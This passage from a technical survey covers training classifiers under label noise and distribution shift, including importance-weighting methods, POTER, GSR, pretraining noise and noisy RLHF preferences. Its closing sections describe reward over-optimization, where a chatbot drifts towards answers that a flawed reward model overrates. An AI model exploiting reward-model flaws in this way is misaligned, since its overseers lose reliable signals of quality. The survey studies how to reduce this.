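| Wildebeest by day | Buffalo | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Buffalo by day | Buffalo | 320 | 320 | 1 |
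| Buffalo by day | Wildebeest | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Wildebeest at dusk | Wildebeest | 40 | 280 | 7 |
| Wildebeest at dusk | Buffalo | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The weight of 7 is the product of two corrections. Dusk photos are 2.8 times as common at the new camera as in training (280 against 100). Among dusk photos, the correct label is 2.5 times as common at the new camera as in training, because volunteers recorded it only 40% of the time. Weights based on the input alone would include only the factor of 2.8. The 60 mislabelled dusk photos would then count as 168 and the 40 correctly labelled ones as 112, so the model would still learn to label dusk photos as buffalo.

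Large weights reduce the information in the sample, because 40 photos now have to represent 280. A common measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which here is 1,000²/2,680, or about 373. The 1,000 noisy photos provide roughly as much information as 373 correctly labelled photos from the new camera.

### Estimating the weights during training

Nobody can fill in such a table for real photos, because every photo is different and the first column is what the volunteers got wrong. Instead, the weights have to come from comparing training photos with reference photos, which requires features that show which photos are alike.

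*Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes a circular dependency. Good weights require good features, which usually come from a trained classifier. But a classifier trained without weights learns from the wrong labels, so its features are biased.

Their method, dynamic importance weighting (DIW), improves the weights and the classifier in alternation. After a short period of ordinary training, it repeats these steps for every batch:

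1. Run a batch of training examples and a batch of reference examples through the current classifier, and calculate their losses.
2. Choose weights that make the distribution of training losses resemble the distribution of reference losses.
3. Update the classifier once, using the weighted training losses.

Step 2 uses kernel mean matching, which finds the weights w that minimize

wᵀKw − 2kᵀw

where K holds the similarities between training examples and k their similarities to the reference examples. The second term rewards weight on examples that resemble the reference set. The first penalizes putting too much weight on examples that resemble one another. The weights must also average about 1 and stay below a fixed maximum.

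With 1,000 correctly labelled images as the reference set, updating the weights throughout training worked better than setting them once:

| Accuracy (%) with 40% symmetric noise, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the raw images | 44.3 | 10.6 |
| Weights set once, from a pretrained classifier | 76.4 | 47.4 |
| Weights updated in every batch (DIW) | 80.4 | 53.7 |

The gains were smaller when label shift was tested on clothing pictures, with some classes 200 times as common as others in training. DIW scored 81.4% and ordinary training scored 79.1%. Even the true weights gave only 80.2%, so better weights could not have helped much.

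The 2020 experiments tested label noise and label shift separately, and DIW may well perform poorly when both are present. The version that Fang and colleagues recommend compares examples only by their loss, so it has no basis for giving different weights to two examples with the same loss. In the earlier worked example, 95 mislabelled majority examples and 45 correctly labelled minority examples all had high losses. If minority examples were common in the reference set, the matching step would increase the weight of all 140.

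A second version compares features within each class and could in principle separate the two groups. However, it needs several examples of every class in each batch, so it could not be used for CIFAR-100.

DIW is also slow, because it solves an optimization problem to completion in every batch. In *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead start from each example's previous weight and improve it with one or a few gradient steps. The features change after every batch, so an exact solution would soon be out of date. In one test on clothing pictures, a pass through the data took 7 to 8.4 seconds instead of 23, and accuracy was at most 1.2 points lower.

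The faster method made weighting practical on the full ImageNet collection, where the original DIW was too slow to finish. With 40% symmetric noise and a reference set of 20,000 correctly labelled images, ordinary training reached 57.7% accuracy. The accelerated method reached 63.3% to 65.9%, depending on how it measured the mismatch between the two sets. The best result used the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the original's kernel method. The paper proves that training converges to a stationary point of the weighted loss, but it does not prove that the weights approach the true ones. The experiments again test label noise and label shift separately.

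### When there is nothing to weight

Weighting can only change how much each training example counts. If a kind of test photo never occurs in training, p_train is zero for those photos and there is no example to weight. The weighted training loss then leaves out their part of the test loss, however accurate the other weights are.

*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with points in four squares, arranged two by two. The training data cover only the left-hand squares, where the upper points are red and the lower points blue. If the colours are arranged the same way in the right-hand squares, a classifier trained with weights extends the pattern and classifies every point correctly. If the colours there are reversed, the weights are the same but the classifier's accuracy is 50%, no better than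 guessing.

Their solution, generalized importance weighting (GIW), divides the reference set into examples that the training data cover and examples that they don't:

1. Train a classifier briefly and use it to extract features from all the images.
2. Fit a one-class support vector machine to the training features. This is a model that learns the region where the training data lie.
3. Use the reference examples inside that region to estimate importance weights, as in DIW.
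4. Add the reference examples outside it directly to the training data.

If α is the share of the test distribution that the training data cover, the objective is

α E_train[w(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y)] + (1 − α) E_outside[ℓ(f(x), y)]

With the true weights and a correct split, this equals the test loss for every model.

In one experiment, a network had to tell odd digits from even ones, but its training set contained only the digits 0 to 3. The reference set had two examples of each of the ten digits. The training set covered eight of these 20, so α was 0.4. Each of the other 12 contributed 5% of the total loss, while the thousands of training examples together contributed 40%. A wrong label on one of those 12 would therefore count as much as an eighth of the training set.

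The other experiments used coloured digits, which were all red in training but red, green or blue in the test, and CIFAR-20, which sorts the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader groups. The CIFAR-20 training data included only two of the five classes in each group. For aquatic mammals, for example, they had beavers and dolphins but no otters, seals or whales. Its reference set had ten images of each of the 100 original classes. All three training sets also had randomly flipped labels:

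| Accuracy (%), 2023 | Odd or even digits, 20% noise | 40% noise | Coloured digits, 20% noise | 40% noise | CIFAR-20, 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set only | 78.9 | 78.9 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Noisy data first, then reference set | 86.3 | 85.4 | 60.2 | 57.1 | 42.5 | 39.5 |
| DIW | 80.1 | 79.0 | 38.0 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 43.2 |
| GIW | 94.6 | 93.7 | 91.0 | 90.1 | 54.2 | 45.5 |

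These experiments test both problems at once, and GIW does best in all of them. On the digits, it loses little accuracy as the noise rate doubles. The results on the harder images are less encouraging. On CIFAR-20, GIW's accuracy fell 14 points, from 59.7% without label noise, when 40% noise was added, and it finished only about two points ahead of DIW.

Noise again changes the ranking of methods on CIFAR-20. Without noise, CCSA, which draws together the features of training and reference examples with the same label, scored 60.9% and GIW scored 59.7%. With 40% noise, CCSA fell to 40.7%, behind GIW at 45.5%.

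GIW depends on splitting the reference set correctly, and some mistakes lower accuracy more than others. In the digit experiment with 20% noise, Fang and colleagues moved half of the uncovered examples into the covered set, which lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 89.0%. Moving half of the covered examples the other way lowered it only to 94.0%. When it is unclear whether a reference example is covered, it is therefore safer to add it to the training data.

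The split can also miss gaps in the training data, because it checks only for similar inputs, not for similar inputs with the correct label. If volunteers recorded every dusk wildebeest as a buffalo, the support vector machine would treat dusk photos as covered. But every dusk photo in the training set would have the wrong label and a true weight of zero, so the model would have no correct example to learn from. The 2023 paper calls such cases very rare, which is reasonable for random errors but less so for consistent mistakes by volunteers.

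### POTER: comparing each class with its reference examples

POTER, the method of Jo and colleagues, avoids both the training loss and the circular dependency. It calculates all the weights once, before training, using features from a network that was not trained on the noisy labels. For images, the network is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

POTER uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Imagine the training examples as piles of sand and the reference examples as holes to fill. For each recorded class, every one of the n training examples starts with 1/n of the sand, and every one of the m reference examples must receive 1/m. If π_ij is the amount moved from training example i to reference example j, the total cost is

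Σ_ij π_ij C_ij, where C_ij = ‖φ(x_i) − φ(x'_j)‖²

Here φ(x) stands for the features of an image, so moving sand between similar images is cheap.

The weights come from the dual form of the same problem, which assigns a number f_i to each training example and g_j to each reference example. These numbers, called dual potentials, maximize the average f plus the average g, subject to f_i + g_j ≤ C_ij for every pair. A high f_i means that giving example i more mass would increase the transport distance between the two sets. This happens if the example is unlike the reference set, or if too many training examples already resemble it.

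To see the effect of crowding, suppose volunteers labeled four photos as water birds. Three have identical features and show the bird at sea, and the fourth shows it in a forest. The reference set contains one sea photo and one forest photo, each with the same features as the volunteers' photos of that kind. The cost between a sea photo and a forest photo is 4.

The three sea photos hold 75% of the sand, but the sea reference photo can take only 50%, so the remaining 25% has to go to the forest reference photo. The potentials that solve this problem are 0 for each sea photo and −4 for the forest photo. A method based on distance alone would treat all four photos equally, because each matches a reference photo perfectly.

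POTER then turns the potentials into weights:

w_i = exp(−f_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(−f_j/τ)

A smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. With τ = 4, the forest photo gets 48% of the total weight and the three sea photos share 52%, close to the even split in the reference set. POTER also gives each class the same total weight and limits the largest weights. It then trains the classifier once on the weighted data.

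Crowding matters in practice too. On Waterbirds with no added noise, Jo and colleagues replaced the optimal transport potentials with distances to the nearest reference examples and left the rest of the method unchanged. Worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 76.7%, and the average weight given to images of land birds on water fell from 6.3 to 1.2.

POTER compares examples only within their recorded class because a shared background can make different birds look alike. Without this restriction, it could match a common water bird at sea to a reference photo of a land bird at sea, and so give the water bird too much weight.

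### Results with random label noise

The comparison includes KNN-RAD, a method designed for noisy labels and spurious features (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024, *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*). KNN-RAD first replaces each label with the majority label among the example's nearest neighbours in feature space. It then trains a deliberately simple classifier, treats the examples that classifier gets wrong as likely minority examples, and retrains the network's last layer with extra weight on them.

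The vote works well if errors are scattered at random. With 15 neighbours from the same true class and 30% noise, the majority is wrong only about 5% of the time. The number of neighbours needed grows with the noise rate, p. According to the theory that Stromberg and colleagues use, it should be proportional to (p/(1 − 2p))² when the classes don't overlap. Going from 10% to 30% noise would then require 36 times as many neighbours.

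Jo and colleagues tested the methods with randomly flipped training labels. The figures for END, the uncertainty-based method described above, come from its own paper:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, no added noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise | CelebA, no added noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 | 89.3 | 54.8 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 70.2 |
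| END | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 77.8 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 78.2 |

The Waterbirds result at 30% noise is impressive because so few water birds on land are correctly labeled. Most of the training photos show land birds on land, so the noise mislabels about 1,050 of these as "water bird", while only about 39 photos of water birds on land keep that label. POTER has to find those 39 among photos with similar backgrounds, so the pretrained features must capture the bird as well as the background.

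POTER's lead over KNN-RAD may partly reflect the test conditions. Stromberg and colleagues assume that the original network learned its features from correct labels, although they expect features to be fairly robust to noise. In the newer comparison, noise affected the whole training process. On CelebA at 30% noise, POTER and END perform almost equally well. On toxic online comments, also at 30% noise, POTER, KNN-RAD and the loss-based method AFR all scored about 63%. Jo and colleagues attribute this to the kind of imbalance in the data. Toxic comments are much rarer than harmless ones, and balancing the classes already corrects most of that imbalance.

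### Noise concentrated in the minority groups

Randomly flipped labels affect every group equally. Jo and colleagues also flipped labels only in the minority groups, which are the birds on mismatched backgrounds in Waterbirds and the blond men in CelebA:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | 10% of minority labels wrong | 30% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, KNN-RAD | 88.1 | 72.6 | 17.9 | 7.5 |
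| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.0 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| CelebA, KNN-RAD | 79.4 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 63.7 |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.6 | 87.6 | 87.2 | 84.8 |

The minority groups make up only 240 of the 4,795 training photos in Waterbirds. Mislabeling 60% of them produces an overall noise rate of 3%. The overall noise rate can therefore be low even when most of one group's labels are wrong.

The neighbour vote fails here because the errors are concentrated in particular groups. If an example's 15 neighbours all come from a group with 60% wrong labels, the majority is wrong 79% of the time, so the vote adds errors. Neighbours from other groups may not help either. For example, the neighbours of a water bird in a forest may be land birds in forests, whose correct labels would be wrong for the water bird.

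POTER's reference set in this test depended on the type of noise. It contained only minority examples when the noise was concentrated in minority groups, and equal numbers of majority and minority examples within each class when the noise was random. A user might not have this advantage, because someone who doesn't know where the errors are can't match the reference set to the noise.

### How good does the reference set have to be?

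Jo and colleagues also varied the quality of the reference set on Waterbirds, without adding noise to the training labels:

| Reference set | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All 599 minority examples from the validation set | 90.9 |
| A random 25% of them | 91.1 |
| A random 10% of them, about 60 photos | 89.8 |
| 599 examples, 10% of labels flipped | 87.9 |
| 599 examples, 20% flipped | 85.7 |
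| 599 examples, 30% flipped | 82.5 |
| The whole validation set, without group labels | 89.3 |

Wrong reference labels do more damage than a small reference set. The 599 reference examples are 466 land birds and 133 water birds, so flipping 30% of the labels mislabels about 140 land birds as water birds and leaves only 93 water birds correctly labeled. About 60% of the examples labeled as water birds are then wrong, so an accuracy of 82.5% is surprisingly good.

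The result without group labels is useful because nobody has to record backgrounds. However, the validation set was already balanced, with about half of each bird type on each background, and a random sample from a real camera may not be balanced this way.

None of these tests combines a small or noisy reference set with noisy training labels, the situation many projects would face. The 60-photo test reduced only the set used for the weights. The other settings, including the use of validation accuracy to select the model, stayed the same, so the result doesn't show that 60 labelled photos are enough for the whole method. Jo and colleagues say that a reference set with entire groups missing remains an open problem.

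### GSR: measuring each example's influence

*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* presents GSR, a method that directly estimates whether a training example helps on the reference set. GSR trains a network on most of the training data and holds back the rest, for example 10%. It then freezes the features and retrains only the last layer on the held-back examples, adjusting the weight of each example after each round.

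The adjustment uses an influence function, which estimates how the loss on the reference set would change if one example had slightly more weight:

influence of example i = −(gradient of the reference loss)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of example i's loss)

H, the Hessian, describes how the weighted training loss curves around its minimum. Calculating it for a whole network would take a great deal of computation, but it is manageable for the last layer.

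Suppose a model has one parameter, the reference loss has a gradient of 2, the example's loss has a gradient of 1, and H is 4. The influence is −2 × 1/4 × 1 = −0.5, so increasing the example's weight would lower the reference loss. If a wrong label changed the example's gradient to −1, the influence would be +0.5. GSR raises the example's weight in the first case and lowers it in the second, but never below zero. It combines the influences on several groups and emphasizes the groups where the model does worst.

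On Waterbirds, GSR reached 92.9% worst-group accuracy with the Hessian and 87.5% when it compared only the gradients.

GSR was robust to 40% wrong labels, but in an easier test than POTER's. The wrong labels were only in the held-back data, so the network had learned its features from the original labels. If the held-back data is 10% of the training set, 40% noise there is 4% noise overall. All layers of POTER's final classifier were trained on data with up to 30% wrong labels.

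### What unlabelled test data can and cannot do

Most research on domain adaptation uses unlabelled examples from the target distribution, because they cost almost nothing to collect. In the dusk photo example, such data would provide the factor of 2.8 but not the 2.5, which depends on the correct labels.

Fang and colleagues (2020) point out that unsupervised domain adaptation usually assumes that either P(Y|X) or P(X|Y) changes little. Label noise can break both assumptions. Yu and colleagues showed that it can also bias estimates of the target's class proportions.

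DANN, a widely used method, trains the features so that a second network can't distinguish source examples from target examples. This can succeed even if it matches different classes to each other. For example, target wildebeest could end up with the same features as source buffalo. The source labels are supposed to keep the classes apart, but they become less reliable as noise increases.

DANN's results in the 2023 experiments were erratic. With only the digits 0 to 3 in training, its accuracy was 87.2% without label noise, 87.3% with 20% noise, and 65.6% with 40%. On CIFAR-20, it fell from 58.1% without noise to 48.3% with 20% noise and 42.3% with 40%. On the coloured digits, it was higher with 40% noise (70.3%) than with none (64.3%), though results there varied by several points between runs.

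### Pseudo-labels as a second source of noise

Another approach is to train on the model's own predictions for the target data, called pseudo-labels, as if they were real labels. A team with noisy source labels might first correct the most suspicious ones, then train a classifier, use it to label photos from the new camera, and train again on both sets. The new photos come from the target distribution, but some of their pseudo-labels are wrong.

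The error rate of the pseudo-labels is the model's error rate on the target data, which can be far higher than the noise rate of the source labels. On TerraIncognita with 20% label noise, ERM++ correctly classified only 45% of the photos from new locations. Pseudo-labels from that model would be wrong 55% of the time, nearly three times as often as the source labels.

Wrong pseudo-labels are also harder to find than volunteers' mistakes. A volunteer's mistake often contradicts what the model has learned, so it tends to have a high loss. A wrong pseudo-label is the model's own prediction, so its loss is low whenever the model was confident. Small-loss selection would then keep it, and training on it makes the model more confident in the same mistake.

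The usual precaution is to keep only confident predictions. It reduces the noise but can bring back part of the shift. Suppose the new camera takes 700 photos by day and 300 at dusk, and the model is right about 95% of the day photos and 40% of the dusk photos. About 22% of the pseudo-labels are then wrong. Now suppose the model is confident about 90% of the day photos and 30% of the dusk photos, with the same accuracy as before. Keeping only these leaves 630 day photos and 90 dusk photos. The noise rate falls to 12%, but dusk photos now make up only 12.5% of the set instead of 30%, and 60% of their labels are still wrong. (All these numbers are invented.)

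A few labelled target photos would reveal the problem. If experts checked 50 randomly chosen dusk photos from this camera, they would find about 30 errors, far too many to be due to chance. More unlabelled photos would not reveal the problem.

### What a reference set costs

The number of photos experts have to label depends mainly on how rare the smallest important group is. If a group makes up 1% of the photos, they have to label about 3,000 random photos to find 30 examples of it. CelebA's validation set contains 19,867 portraits but only 182 blond men. Choosing likely examples in advance would save work, but the set would no longer represent the test distribution unless the team corrected for how it chose them.

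The reference sets in these experiments range from 20 digits to 20,000 ImageNet images. Waterbirds has 1,199 validation photos, a quarter as many as its training set. A wildlife project may also need a new reference set for each new site, and another when the seasons change. Fang and colleagues say GIW is limited by needing a reference set that comes from exactly the test distribution and is not very small. Projects often also use the same labelled photos to choose a method's settings, which can make the method look more accurate than it is.

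### Would it be enough to train on the reference set?

Training a network from scratch on the reference set alone works poorly. In the accelerated method's ImageNet experiment, it reached 11.6% accuracy even with 20,000 correct labels, while ordinary training on the noisy labels reached 57.7%. The noisy data contain far more variety, and most of their labels are still right.

Training on the noisy data first and then on the reference set is a much stronger alternative. In the tests with 40% noise and missing digits or colours, it beat DIW by 85.4% to 79.0% and by 57.1% to 39.0%. It lost to DIW on CIFAR-20, and GIW beat it in every test. But GIW also trains directly on part of the reference set, so its success is partly evidence for direct training, at least in regions the noisy data don't cover.

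An even simpler option is to keep the features that a network learned from the noisy data and retrain only its last layer on the reference set. This method, called deep feature reweighting or DFR, balances the groups in the reference set first. The GSR paper compares the two approaches without added noise:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | Sentence pairs | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
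| DFR, last layer trained on the reference set | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| GSR, reference set used only to weight other examples | 92.9 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 |

Using the reference set for weights is better on the two text datasets, worse on CelebA and no different on Waterbirds. The average gain is one point.

DFR should be a strong competitor on noisy data, because wrong training labels can harm its last layer only through the features. Yet the noise experiments for POTER don't include it. Even without added noise, Jo and colleagues compare POTER only with a version of DFR that retrains on the *training* set, which scored 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. The version trained on the reference set did better in the GSR paper, and its 92.9% on Waterbirds is two points above POTER's score. The GSR noise test doesn't show how well DFR handles noisy training labels either, because wrong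 labels in the held-back data would not affect a last layer trained only on trusted examples.

It is therefore unclear how much of POTER's 85.3% at 30% noise comes from its weights and how much from having several hundred correct labels. Running DFR on features learned from the same noisy photos would show this, with little extra computation because DFR retrains only the last layer.

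## How does the problem appear in pretrained and language models?

Developers now build most image and language systems in stages. They pretrain a large network on a broad collection of data, often from the web, and then adapt it to a narrower task. Each stage has its own labels and its own data distribution, so both problems can enter more than once:

| Stage | Possible label errors | Possible shift |
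|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Wrong classes or captions, garbled text | The later task has different images or text |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | A rater picks the worse of two answers | The trained model writes answers unlike the ones people rated |
| Answering a prompt | Wrong examples in the prompt | Prompts or tasks unlike those in training |
| Learning from a weaker model | The weaker model's mistakes | Data unlike the weaker model's training data |

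People who adapt a pretrained network usually can't see the data it was pretrained on. They can't reweight or relabel examples they don't have, so most of the methods described so far can't address errors in that data.

### Wrong labels in the pretraining data

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how label errors in pretraining data affect later tasks. They pretrained ResNet-50 networks on data with 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% noise. Some networks learned to classify ImageNet photos, with noise added by randomly changing class labels. Others learned to match 15 million web images with captions, as CLIP does, with noise added by swapping captions.

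They then froze each network and trained only a linear classifier on its features. For the ID score, they trained and tested the classifier on the same dataset, and repeated this for 14 datasets. For the OOD score, they trained it on photos or sketches from DomainNet and tested it on the other styles. For the caption-based networks, they also trained classifiers on ImageNet and tested them on six ImageNet variants. ID and OOD here describe how the test data relate to the classifier's training data, not to the pretraining data.

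Average ID accuracy rose with 5% or 10% noise in pretraining and fell with more. OOD accuracy fell with any amount of noise, and more noise lowered it further. Accuracy on ImageNet itself also fell, from 79.96% without noise to 79.18% at 5% and 73.11% at 30%. A team that compares pretrained networks by ID accuracy on its own task could therefore choose one with noisier pretraining and do worse after a shift.

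Chen and colleagues look for the cause in the singular values of the features, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly the features vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With p_i = σ_i / Σ_j σ_j, they calculate two quantities:

singular value entropy = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

largest singular value ratio = −ln p₁

Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give an entropy of 0.64 and a ratio of 0.22. Values of 5, 3 and 2 give 1.03 and 0.69, because the variation is spread more evenly. Pretraining noise also made the variation in the features more even. According to the paper, a new classifier can then use a few more directions, which helps on ID data until the extra directions mostly encode noise, but the strongest direction, which earlier work had linked to good transfer, becomes weaker, which lowers OOD accuracy. The evidence for this explanation is mainly a correlation across datasets.

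### NMTune

The proposed fix, NMTune, freezes the pretrained network, inserts a small trainable network between its features and the classifier, and adds three penalties to the usual loss. The first keeps the new features close to the old ones, the second discourages different features from carrying the same information, and the third increases the largest singular value's share. The last two partly conflict, since the second penalty is meant to spread the variation out.

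Chen and colleagues tested NMTune on public models that had learned from noisy web data:

| Accuracy (%) | ID, linear classifier | ID, extra layers only | ID, NMTune | OOD, linear classifier | OOD, extra layers only | OOD, NMTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 (images) | 76.7 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 46.8 |
| Swin-L (images) | 81.9 | 82.5 | 84.2 | 50.9 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| ConvNext-L (images and captions) | 88.9 | 88.5 | 89.5 | 66.9 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
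| text-ada-002 (text) | 57.0 | 63.9 | 66.0 | 44.1 | 51.3 | 53.5 |

NMTune gives every model in the table its highest ID and OOD accuracy, but much of the OOD gain comes from the extra layers alone. For text-ada-002, an OpenAI model available only through an online service, they add 7.2 of the 9.4 points. Nobody knows how many labels were wrong in these models' pretraining data, so the table shows that NMTune improves features but not that it undoes the effects of noise. The controlled experiments are better evidence that it does, because in them NMTune made the cleanly pretrained network the best on ID data and narrowed its OOD lead over the network pretrained with 5% noise.

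### Does the pattern hold more widely?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in an extended version, *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, with a vision transformer and up to 27 million captioned images. The pattern also held when they adapted more than the last layer, though the differences shrank. When they retrained every weight, pretraining noise made little difference to ResNet-50 but still mattered for the larger transformer.

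Another experiment put wrong labels in both the pretraining data and the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 data used for adaptation, with up to 50% noise in the adaptation data. Networks pretrained with 5% or 10% noise still usually beat the one pretrained on clean labels. NMTune helped when fewer than about 40% of the adaptation labels were wrong. Above that, it did worse than a plain linear classifier because none of its penalties protects against wrong labels. The experiment used ordinary CIFAR test images, so it doesn't show how noise in both stages affects performance under distribution shift.

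Pretraining without labels, which produced the DINOv2 features used in the simple recipe described earlier, avoids wrong classes. Language models also learn without human labels, but each word in their training text serves as the label for the words before it. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on web text mixed with random tokens, the word fragments that such models process. Even when 20% of the data was random, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. On text from arXiv and Wikipedia, the models trained with noise did slightly better than the one trained without it.

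This result differs from the image results because the noise is different. Real text almost never begins like a string of random tokens, so the model can learn to handle the two separately. The random strings add useless inputs but do not change the most likely next word after a sensible sentence. The experiment does not include web pages that state false claims in good English, which would be much closer to wrong labels.

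The loss also did not reliably predict performance on later tasks. Random tokens from a narrow part of the vocabulary raised the loss less than random tokens spread evenly across it, yet average accuracy on four text-classification tasks fell from 71.2% to 69.8% with a linear classifier. The drop disappeared with a slightly larger classifier. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) still describes the noise tolerance of language models in pretraining as underexplored.

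### Wrong examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. These examples act as a training set, and some of their answers may be wrong.

Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, study a setting called the attention temperature, τ, which controls how sharply the model concentrates on particular parts of its input. For a simplified model that predicts numbers, they derive an expected error of the form

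a/τ² − b/τ + c

where a, b and c depend on the model and the test data. The error is lowest at τ = 2a/b. Noise in the examples' answers increases a but not b. If b is 2 and noise raises a from 1 to 1.5, the best temperature rises from 1 to 1.5, so the model should spread its attention over more examples instead of trusting a few.

They also report that adjusting the temperature improved the performance of GPT-2 and Llama2-7B, two older models, on question-answering tasks with noisy examples. To use the exact formula, a user would have to estimate the noise level and the distribution of the test data.

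### What a flipped preference does to a reward model

Chatbot developers often train on comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A *reward model* learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score r. Developers then train the chatbot, called the *policy*, to write answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

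The usual loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, d = r(chosen) − r(rejected):

ℓ(d) = −ln σ(d), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

Suppose the reward model scores a good answer 2 points above a bad one. If the rater chose the good answer, the loss is 0.13. If the rater chose the bad one by mistake, the score difference d (chosen minus rejected) is −2 and the loss is 2.13. The mislabeled comparison also produces a gradient on the scores more than seven times as large (0.88 versus 0.12).

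Randomly flipped preference labels mostly make the reward model less confident, but they don't change which answer it scores higher. If one answer is always better and raters flip 25% of comparisons, the score difference that best fits the labels is ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1. Without flips, it would grow without limit. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that preserving the order of the answers is enough for the policy to improve, but notes that real flips are often more likely in one direction than the other.

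With a known flip rate ε, a correction can remove the bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model:

ℓ_robust = [(1 − ε) ℓ(d) − ε ℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.25 and a true difference of 2, a correct comparison has a corrected loss of −0.87 and a flipped one has a corrected loss of 3.13. Their average, with weights of 75% and 25%, is 0.13, which equals the uncorrected loss on a correct label. The correction also makes the loss vary more between examples, and this variation grows as ε approaches 0.5, where the denominator is zero and the labels carry no information.

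### Estimating how many preferences are wrong

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) wrote the standard early study, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They cite agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labelers. To find suspect comparisons, they trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of about 170,000 comparisons, and averaged the models' score differences between the chosen and rejected answers. For about 25% of the comparisons, the average favoured the answer the rater had rejected.

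GPT-4, as a second judge on validation data, agreed with the original rater on 95.6% of the 500 comparisons with the highest average differences and on 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. A reward model trained only on the most suspect 20% of the training data did worse than guessing, but training on the same data with the labels flipped produced a useful model. In *RLTHF* (2025), flipping the labels on the suspect 25% of HH-RLHF also led to better DPO models than leaving them unchanged.

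The 25% figure is not necessarily the true error rate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) ran a different detector, Cleanlab, on HH-RLHF and flagged 39% of the comparisons. Both detectors rely on disagreement with a trained model, so they would also flag a rare but reasonable preference, just as a buffalo on dry grass has a high loss.

### Why errors matter more as the policy changes

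A reward model learns from raters' comparisons of answers from an early version of the chatbot. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including kinds that were rare among those the raters compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift that optimization creates, and gives answer length as an example of a feature that a reward model may wrongly rely on.

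Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the early chatbot's answers are long, confident and wrong, and that raters liked them so often that the reward model scores them above everything else. The flaw barely shows up in ordinary test comparisons. But if the system writes 16 answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, it will keep a flawed answer whenever there is one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.98^16, or 28%, and with 64 answers it is 73%. The share of flawed answers is the weak-signal term in the inequality for combined noise and shift, so that term grows from 2% to 73% without any new labeling mistakes.

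As a safeguard, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from its early version. Wang, Zheng and colleagues removed this penalty to see the effect of the reward model more clearly. The policy's distance from that early version rose sharply and erratically late in training with the ordinary reward model, but steadily with reward models trained after suspect labels were flipped or softened. GPT-4 also judged the chatbots trained with these modified reward models to be better, by a wide margin on harmful prompts and a smaller one on requests for help.

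They dealt with the shift through a second method, MetaRM, which uses unlabelled answers from the current policy. At each step it does the following:

1. Nudge a copy of the reward model so that its scores for the new answers differ more.
2. Calculate the ordinary loss of this copy on the old rated comparisons.
3. Use that loss to update the original reward model.

GPT-4 judged the best MetaRM chatbots more helpful than ordinarily trained ones in 65% of cases and less helpful in 5%. For summaries, the figures were 62% and 31%. The MetaRM models also kept an advantage on prompts from other datasets. But repeating the procedure stopped helping after three or four rounds, and a larger difference between two answers' scores doesn't necessarily mean the better answer scored higher. The old labels are still the only basis for deciding which of two new answers is better. The MetaRM comparisons also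 don't include the label corrections, so they don't show how the two remedies work together.

### Later tests of noise and shift together

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) comes closer to a joint test. Human judges found that ordinary training without added noise improved the chatbot for 79 steps but had made it much worse by step 158, while the reward model's score kept rising. With 15% label noise added to the reward models' training data, every training algorithm ended with a lower "gold" reward, the score from a separate model that stands in for the true preferences. The proposed method, BSPO, still did best. The experiment shows that noise does harm while the policy is shifting, but it doesn't test whether noise does more harm than it would without the shift.

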